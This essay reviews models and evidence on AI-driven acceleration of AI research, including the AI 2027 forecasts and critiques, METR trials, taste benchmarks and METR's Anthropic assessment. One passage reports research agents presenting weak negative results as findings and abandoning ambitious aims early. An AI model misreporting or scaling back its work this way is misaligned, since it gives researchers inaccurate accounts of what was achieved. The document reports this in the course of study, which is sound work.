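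Eth and Davidson think a shortage of compute would slow progress without necessarily preventing an explosion. Better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need, so the same chips could run more and more of them. This works only if small experiments remain informative. Some evidence suggests that recent algorithmic gains mostly appear in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a better algorithm is useless until a company has enough compute to exploit it. With a fixed number of chips, AI's abilities would then stop improving however good the algorithms became. They add that companies may have found algorithms suited to large scale simply because they expected to have more compute.

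Retraining also causes delay, because many improvements do not help the AI researchers themselves until a company has trained a new model, which can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms would shorten training too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) calculates how much the delay matters, using a reproduction number like the one for an infectious disease. This number compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how much harder further progress becomes. If it is above 1, gains grow from one generation of AI to the next, but they can multiply by at most that number in each development cycle. For example, if the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the extra progress grows by a factor of at most 2.25 a year. More researchers or chips cannot raise that limit unless they shorten the cycle.

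Burtsev also shows that companies could cross the threshold together even if none would alone. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own improvements and gain another 0.5 from each other's, through published papers or shared tools. Their combined number is 1.1. Most forecasters model only a single leading company, which leaves out this effect.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

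The scenario *AI 2027* came with a forecast of when AI would become a superhuman coder, a milestone defined before the Automated Coder (AC) and somewhat more demanding. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as AI that would let a company use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers.

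One of their two methods extrapolated METR's time horizons, starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes that was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on such tasks, while Jurkovic guessed six weeks. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to growth in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth in which each took 10% more. The model then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and shortened the total time to account for AI helping with research along the way.

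The other method started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and added time to close the gaps between those tasks and real research engineering. For example, Lifland allowed 18 months for handling longer tasks, 6 for working without ready-made tests and 3 for handling large codebases. His guesses for the seven gaps add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 pace of progress, and the model again shortened the total.

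Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians from these methods were 2027 or 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the second method with their own guesses and got 2032. After adjusting for what the models left out, Jurkovic chose 2028, Lifland 2030 and the FutureSearch group 2033.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its main target was the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, all the doublings together take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon after t months is

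H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

and becomes infinite at t = 45, around the end of 2028. The starting horizon only multiplies the result, so it has no effect on that date. Before any allowance for AI's help with research, this curve reaches a horizon of ten working years after about 37 months. If the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would still get there after 45 months. Making the AI 60 billion times worse would delay the forecast by only eight months.

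titotal also ran the model backwards. The result implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022 because of AI's help, although Jurkovic's own estimate for algorithmic progress was 3% to 30%. Finally, titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data, with three adjustable numbers each. Both fitted the 11 data points about equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

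AI Futures Project replied briefly at the time and at length in December, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It accepted that running the model backwards had exposed a bug. AI's contribution to research speed was supposed to grow exponentially from a multiplier of 1.1 to one of 8.5, reaching 1.87 halfway, but the code gave 3.06 because it didn't subtract 1 from the multipliers before interpolating. Fixing this moved the median date by nine months. With all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

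The authors kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight than 45%. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. If finite effective compute is enough to build one, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also rejected the nanosecond example because, in their view, how long a doubling takes depends on how capable AI already is, so a much worse AI should start with much longer doublings.

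That reply addresses the odd example but not the underlying problem. The argument from infinite horizons implies that growth must accelerate eventually, but it gives little indication of when or how sharply, and the date depends heavily on both. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months instead of 45. Lifland later tried to check the 10% figure by estimating how hard doublings would be at different horizon lengths, without looking at what his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks suggested that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, and comparing weeks with years suggested 30%. He described these as rough intuitions.

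*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model has to match past data. The critic, titotal, wants strong evidence for a model before anyone bases decisions on it. The AI 2027 forecasters answer that people have to make such decisions anyway, such as whether to start a long course of study, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This is a reasonable defence of publishing the model, but it gives no reason to trust the model's dates.

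### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025 with one that follows the leading company through three stages.

In the first, AI takes over coding. The model sets the effective compute that an AC requires by extending a trend, originally the time-horizon trend. It then calculates when the company will have that much, given the growth in its chips and staff and the help it gets from AI. The share of coding that AI can do follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 105%, so it can pass 100%, at which point people have no coding left to do.

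In the second stage, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste. Once coding is fast, compute limits how many experiments the company can run, so choosing the right ones becomes more valuable. The forecasters guess that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth about four times as much as one chosen by a typical colleague. To estimate how quickly AI will improve from typical to top research taste, they looked at how quickly it had gone from weak to strong human performance on other measures.

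In the third stage, AI does all the research and its taste goes beyond the human range. Much as in the one-parameter model, the question is whether taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. With the median parameters, it does not. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's uplift to research would take 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.79 in the one-parameter model. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. More chips and better coding also speed up progress, so takeoff can be fast even if improvements in taste alone are not enough. With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26% chance of going from an AC to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% in under three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds better hardware.

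With Lifland's median parameters, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the January 2027 date from the old model with the accelerating curve. About two of those years come from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point. The old model left out diminishing returns, so a permanent doubling of research speed made software improve twice as fast forever. Under S = E^r, the growth rate would gradually fall back. Updated parameters, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments each added about a year.

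The group says that these changes to the model moved its views more than the new evidence of the preceding months did. Evidence then moved its views the other way, and by the Q1 2026 update Kokotajlo's median for an AC had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group began to simulate the time needed to train each new model, which it had previously ignored, and very fast takeoffs became less likely.

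The milestones after the second stage are less certain because the model calculates AI's research ability and converts it only very roughly into general ability. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the two could diverge if AI improves mainly at work that a computer can check, such as making algorithms more efficient. Software progress could then accelerate with little effect on the wider economy. Even within AI research, the acceleration could be short-lived. For example, if two steps of training each use half the compute and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, total compute falls by only about half.

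### A simpler model from METR

Thomas Kwa of METR wrote a model with 8 parameters instead of 33, partly to find out whether the complexity was necessary. In METR's version, software quality S and the share f of AI R&D tasks that AI can do push each other up:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (M / CS)^v)

L is human labour and C is compute. People work only on tasks that AI cannot do, so as the automated share f rises from 50% to 90% to 99%, the labour available for each remaining task rises from 2L to 10L to 100L. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. M is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v controls how quickly further progress automates the rest.

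Kwa estimated that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026 and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. In the model, going from 50% to 73% automation takes an efficiency gain of between 4.5-fold and 67-fold, and compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly. The median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and in most simulations research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times higher.

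Most of the assumptions are deliberately cautious. AI never automates everything, research taste is not modelled as a separate skill, and extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another. The feedback loop between software and research is also too weak to sustain itself. Once most tasks are automated, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(αv−β) if labour and compute stay fixed. In Kwa's ranges, αv is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so the exponent is negative and growth slows. The model still reaches 99% automation because companies keep adding chips, so a forecast of automated research in the early 2030s does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

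The date is most sensitive to β and v. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the median only to 2034. The relative importance of labour and compute has little effect on the date, because both grow quickly.

The AI Futures Model, by contrast, is very sensitive to the ratio between successive doublings of the time horizon, which titotal had criticised. Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the model's date for the AC from 2028 to 2049. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to pin the ratio down, and left it out of the simpler model. Kokotajlo also checked and found a smaller but still large effect. With purely exponential growth and his other guesses unchanged, the AC arrived in 2034, five years later than before. If he also assumed that horizons would keep doubling every four months, it arrived in 2030. This sensitivity is one reason the group now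 relies more on uplift.

Kwa suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The simpler model only partly supports this, because it borrows much of its structure from the larger one and its parameter values are Kwa's educated guesses, some of them taken from other forecasters. He also could not test it on earlier years, because AI did too little research before 2025 for the effect to show up in the data.

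### What nobody has measured

The models are most useful for showing which assumptions matter. The one-parameter model identifies a threshold, METR's model shows that automation does not require crossing it, and comparing the two AI Futures models shows that leaving out diminishing returns can shift a date by years. The inputs are too uncertain for the models to predict dates reliably. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. Running thousands of simulations shows how much the date varies across those guesses, but provides no evidence about whether the guesses are right.

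| Parameter | What is known | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates for the largest models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year | The training compute of models released since 2024 |
| Research spending on running AI agents | OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, but not what the share was | Spending figures from AI companies |
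| How well labour replaces compute | One inconclusive study | Experiments that vary the two separately, or a survey of managers |
| Research effort gained from a better model | Mostly staff members' own reports | Controlled trials that compare successive models |
| How quickly research taste improves | Comparisons with other abilities and early test results | Tests of AI and researchers on the same decisions |

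AI companies already have some of this information, such as their spending on each input, and could publish it without running experiments. The effect of a better model on research is harder to establish, and researchers can't infer it from benchmark trends. Burtsev points out that progress can be fast without a self-amplifying loop because a company has many chips and good researchers. Conversely, a loop that has just become self-amplifying may at first be too slow to notice. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure how much each generation of AI contributes to building the next.

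## Controlled experiments on AI doing research work

Controlled experiments can supply some of the numbers that the mathematical models lack. In one kind, researchers randomly choose who may use AI and compare how long the work takes. In another, people and AI agents attempt the same problems on the same budget. Unlike staff surveys, neither kind needs engineers' opinions of their own speed. But good experiments are slow and expensive, so they have covered only small pieces of research.

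### Software development with and without AI

METR ran the best-known trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on those projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. The 246 jobs took two hours on average.

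When the developers could use AI, most worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%.

Because the developers listed the jobs before the coin flip, AI could not improve the result just by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. They also did real work, which required them to understand other people's code and satisfy reviewers. Experiments with a set task often find that AI helps. For example, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same task and estimated that AI cut the time it took by about 21%. METR's developers may have had less to gain because they knew their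 projects so well.

The trial is good evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Its result was already dated when METR published it in July 2025, and it is poor evidence about present models. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that newer models needed much less guidance and that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

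METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. The table shows the results from METR (2026), with changes in time converted to uplift.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Uplift | Confidence interval for uplift |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 0.84x | 0.72x to 0.98x |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x |
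| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x |

The second trial produced separate speedup estimates for two groups, 1.04x and 1.2x, and the interval around each includes 1x (no speedup). Forecasters often quote the two estimates as a single range.

METR thinks the true effect was larger. Some developers refused to take part because it meant doing half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

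Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI. AI speeds up eight of them by 1.1x and the other two by 10x, so all ten take about 75 hours instead of 100, an uplift of 1.34x. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, METR measures an uplift of 1.1x.

Selection probably lowered the measured speedup by only a limited amount. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of only about 20% even with generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers. But it extrapolated those assumptions from the developers and tasks METR observed, and the most enthusiastic AI users may have been quite different. Agents also made the timings unreliable, because a developer who ran three at once might record an hour for each of three tasks but finish all of them within the same hour.

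METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot in which every participant could use AI. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. The equations for recursive self-improvement require this kind of comparison between successive models. However, the pilot does not show how much faster either group was than people without AI, and it covers a single task on which progress is easy to measure by timing the script.

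### Agents against engineers

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues published in 2024, gives human experts and AI agents the same seven machine learning engineering problems, with the same time limits and automatic scoring. The best agents of the time scored higher than the experts when both had two hours, but lower when both had eight.

An agent can write and test code far faster than a person, so within two hours it has made many attempts and found the easy improvements. A person may spend much of that time reading the code and setting up, but keeps learning from failed attempts. METR's Tom Cunningham describes a similar pattern in spending in *Expenditure on Agents* (2026), arguing that agents can either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all, so further spending on them soon stops helping. Whether the agent or the person does better therefore depends on the budget, and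 a lead at two hours is weak evidence about who would do better on a project that lasts months.

Giving agents and experts equal time also doesn't equalize cost, because an hour of an agent's work is usually much cheaper than an hour of an expert's. In July 2026 METR proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become better value. It tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. METR estimated very roughly that each further 1% improvement currently costs $2,500 in human labour. The technology news site The Decoder pointed out that Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 came out too late for the study.

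The newest models do very well on research tasks with checkable results. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 in September 2026 and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks, mainly because of its performance on a low-budget version of the speedrun. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D.

Automatic scores make these contests easy to repeat and hard to dispute, but they leave out a lot of what engineers do. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. The contests also give each competitor a small, separate piece of code and quick feedback. At an AI company, hundreds of people may depend on the same code, and the results of a large training run can take weeks.

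### Open-ended research

Researchers have no automatic way to score whether an agent has answered an interesting question. Some developers submit AI-written papers to conferences, but reviewers disagree a great deal, and a developer can submit many papers and mention only the ones that get in. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and had the papers' authors review what the agent wrote. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing credit.

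The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, then tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents mostly added caveats to the paper and carried on. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

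Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may also have preferred their own methods. The comparison was also unequal, because the authors had worked on their questions for months. But the agents did not run out of time or money, so more of either would probably not have been enough. Stronger models might do better, and Opus 5 was already available when the paper appeared in August.

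Later tests suggest that the gap had not closed by the end of the year. Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it cannot, based on early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work that Epoch AI's staff needed done, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

### Scoring research taste

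The AI Futures Project had to guess how quickly AI's research taste improves. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of it. Their organisation, P-Zero Research, wrote eight AI research problems, such as how to select training data, and recruited 24 human experts to attempt them.

The test separates taste from coding ability by having the person or model under test only describe experiments and interpret the results, while the same AI coder runs everyone's experiments. Each attempt can use one high-end chip for 40 hours. The test measures taste by how little computing it takes to reach a given score. If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2x.

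Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03x, while Opus 5.5 reached 2.3x (95% confidence interval 1.15x to 4.37x). A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

The quality of the final results grew much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. One likely reason is that progress on these problems flattens out. Suppose an expert scores 95 after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model that does slightly more than 5% better at every point reaches 100 in 20 hours, a multiplier of 2x. A company using this model would get the expert's result in half the time, but if it let the model run for the full 40 hours, the result would be only slightly more than 5% better.

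Agents have become better at using a long time budget, which was their weakness in RE-Bench. GPT-5 improved its solution after the thirtieth hour in 21% of runs, and Fable 5.1 did so in 43%. The best human experts were still more careful to distinguish real improvements from chance. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while the experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much its result varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

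Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for components that were new to the literature and found none in 540 of the models' final submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts did not invent anything either. The test therefore shows that models can match experts at combining and adjusting known methods, but it does not show which would be better at finding new ones.

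Its problems are easier to score than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x and Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion, though the drops could be due to chance because there were so few problems. The experts could see their scores, so comparing them with these lower figures is probably unfair to the models. Still, if Opus 5.5 also lost half its multiplier, it would only be about level with the experts.

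Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model and kept Kokotajlo's other parameters. This raised the model's probability that improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of AI's research uplift faster than the last from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a trend less than a year old continues, that it holds for experiments far larger than one chip can run, and that AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as it gets better at solving them.

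There is some evidence against that last assumption. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other researchers, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The 77% somewhat overstates people's judgment, because the study kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, from researchers who had discussed their disagreements and felt confident. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with expert opinion, and the experts could be wrong.

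In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025, had them write proposals, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models reached 18% of the human level at matching the published ideas. A brilliant proposal that no one else thought of would score nothing on this measure, but experts who reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper.

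*rTaste* (2026) found that a team of agents discussing what to try did not, on average, propose measurably better first experiments than a single agent using the same model.

The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports a comparison more favourable to AI. Anthropic took moments just before a researcher went on a detour, asked a model what it would do next, and had another Claude model, which knew how things turned out, choose between the model's step and the researcher's. The judge preferred the AI's step in 50% of cases for Opus 4.7 and 60% for a Mythos model. Choosing moments before a detour makes the researchers look worse than usual, so 50% does not mean that the model's taste equalled theirs.

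### From a faster task to a faster project

A speedup measured on one task does not carry over to a whole research programme. Any step that AI does not speed up, such as choosing questions or waiting for experiments, limits the total gain. If coding takes 50 days of a 100-day project and AI makes it five times faster, the project still takes 60 days, a speedup of 1.67x.

In general, if a share f of the original time becomes s times faster, the total speedup is

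1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The table shows how the total depends on both numbers.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 2x on that share | 5x | 100x | Upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 1.14x | 1.25x | 1.33x | 1.33x |
| 50% | 1.33x | 1.67x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 90% | 1.82x | 3.57x | 9.17x | 10x |

Experiments with a single task can at best estimate s, the speedup on that task. They do not measure f, the task's share of the whole project, which matters just as much and probably differs between companies. If coding takes up half of a 100-day project, making it five times faster cuts the project to 60 days, a speedup of 1.67x. The other work still takes 50 days, so making coding ten times faster would raise the overall speedup only to 1.82x. Poor code reduces the gain further. If coding is five times faster but people spend 10 extra days checking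 and repairing what the AI wrote, the project takes 70 days and the speedup is 1.43x.

Better research taste can speed up the other half. If those 50 days are spent entirely on running experiments, and AI chooses experiments well enough to halve the computing needed, they fall to 25. With fivefold faster coding, the project then takes 35 days, a speedup of about 2.9x. The TasteVal results therefore matter a lot for timelines, provided that they hold for large experiments.

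People also change what they work on when they have AI, so the speedup is ambiguous. METR distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. Consider an engineer who used to spend 36 hours a week on difficult code and 4 on making charts. AI makes charts ten times faster but doesn't speed up the coding, so the old week's work now takes 36.4 hours, an uplift of 1.1x. The engineer then switches to spending 20 hours a week on each. Without AI, the new week's work would have taken 220 hours, an uplift of 5.5x. The gain in value is probably somewhere in between, because most of the extra charts were not worth making before.

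Even an accurate estimate of AI's speedup on a whole project may not hold for long. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty argue that each new model brings a one-time jump in progress, as agents make improvements that earlier models could not. On this view, a laboratory that measured its speedup soon after getting a new model would overestimate how fast it could keep progressing with that model. To sustain the pace, it would need to keep getting better models.

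## Measurements inside AI companies

An AI company knows much more about how fast it is progressing than outsiders do. It has test scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used for each, and figures on its staff and their use of AI. In 2026 Anthropic let METR study much of this material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason. Within days, some forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier by a year or more.

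### Eleven weeks of access

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, but worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could decline requests for data, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that it declined some.

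METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication.

### Two rates of growth

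METR first asked whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the score's growth rate since October 2025 with its earlier rate. For example, if a score had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in a year, the acceleration would be 1.9x.

METR estimated a 1.9x acceleration for Anthropic, meaning that the company made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the previous two. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the scale itself. The scale depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and stretching its hard end makes recent gains look larger. Under other assumptions, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1x, which would mean hardly any acceleration,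 to 2.9x. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make later growth look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores distort the combined trend.

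EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that a slow start by Anthropic could also have raised the estimate of its acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's score used to rise by 8 points a year while the industry's rose by 11. If Anthropic's score now rises by 15 points a year, that is 1.9x its own earlier rate but only 1.4x the industry's.

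It also matters whether the pace has changed permanently. A company that normally gains 10 points a year and gets a one-time boost of 9 from an unusually good model will gain 19 points that year, then go back to 10. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who saw only public models could describe the past year this way, with the jump at Claude Mythos. The scores of the unreleased models make a lasting change more likely. METR could place those models on the same timeline as the others by using the day when most of Anthropic's employees got access to them.

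METR's time horizons, which come mostly from released models, show less sign of a recent change. The latest doubling time is no shorter than the one METR measured earlier for models from 2024 onwards, although METR has changed its tasks since then.

METR's overall judgment of about 2x also draws on evidence it could not publish. The 2x figure is the pace in October 2026 relative to the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and it applies only to tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer or language model can grade. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x, and some team members did not agree with the central figure.

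### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It based this estimate partly on confidently ruling out faster growth in training compute, but other causes are harder to exclude. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. It believes AI had become the main cause by October 2026, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

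A company could also speed up research by moving chips from safety work to capabilities work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between the two. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

The interviews show how AI could have such an effect without running the research itself. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

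The next table shows how much the result depends on METR's two estimates. Each entry is the pace of progress that AI alone would explain, calculated by adding AI's share of the increase to the old pace of 1x.

| Overall pace | If AI caused 50% of the increase | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.3x (METR's low figure) | 1.15x | 1.24x |
| 1.4x (all developers' models) | 1.2x | 1.32x |
| 1.9x (Anthropic's models) | 1.45x | 1.72x |
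| 3x (METR's high figure) | 2x | 2.6x |

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures from training, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

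The hidden evidence may not be conclusive either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. It also concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. The 80% is therefore best read as the opinion of well-informed outsiders rather than a measurement.

### Anthropic's own figures

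Anthropic had published several measures of its own before METR arrived. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts how much code each person contributes. That figure was 2.5 times its 2021 to 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says the 8x figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

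Tom's Hardware reported other figures that Anthropic published in June. Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster than the original in April 2026. The figures were unaudited and appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public.

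Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answers were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it.

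Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the fourfold uplift staff reported in the spring, taken literally, would mean the company would be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up entirely and have its technical staff do all their work, including meetings, thinking and writing, four times as fast. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely.

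One reason for doubt is that people may report how much faster they work when the question is how much more they achieve. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found a median speedup of 3x but a median increase of only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. Participants estimated the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. Anthropic's staff reported much faster growth, saying in informal Slack emoji polls in October 2026 that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

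| Figure | What it measures | Date |
|---:|---|---|
| 52x | Speed of one piece of training code after a model has improved it | April 2026 |
| 12x | Staff members' informal estimates of their own speedup | October 2026 |
| 8x | Lines of code per person | April to June 2026 |
| 4x | Staff members' productivity, by their own account | Spring 2026 |
| 1.9x | Growth rate of the models' benchmark scores | Year to October 2026 |

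These figures could all be accurate, because a large speedup on one part of the work produces a much smaller speedup overall.

Anthropic has also published a chart of the percentage of its R&D tasks at various levels of automation. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads internal research by mid-2027 and automation is nearly complete by the end of that year. The chart counts tasks but doesn't show how important or difficult each one is. If the last few percent consist of choosing research directions, they could take longer to automate than all the other tasks.

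### What eight times more code implies

Kwa (2026) tried to calculate how much more research Anthropic's staff get done if each produces eight times as much code. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

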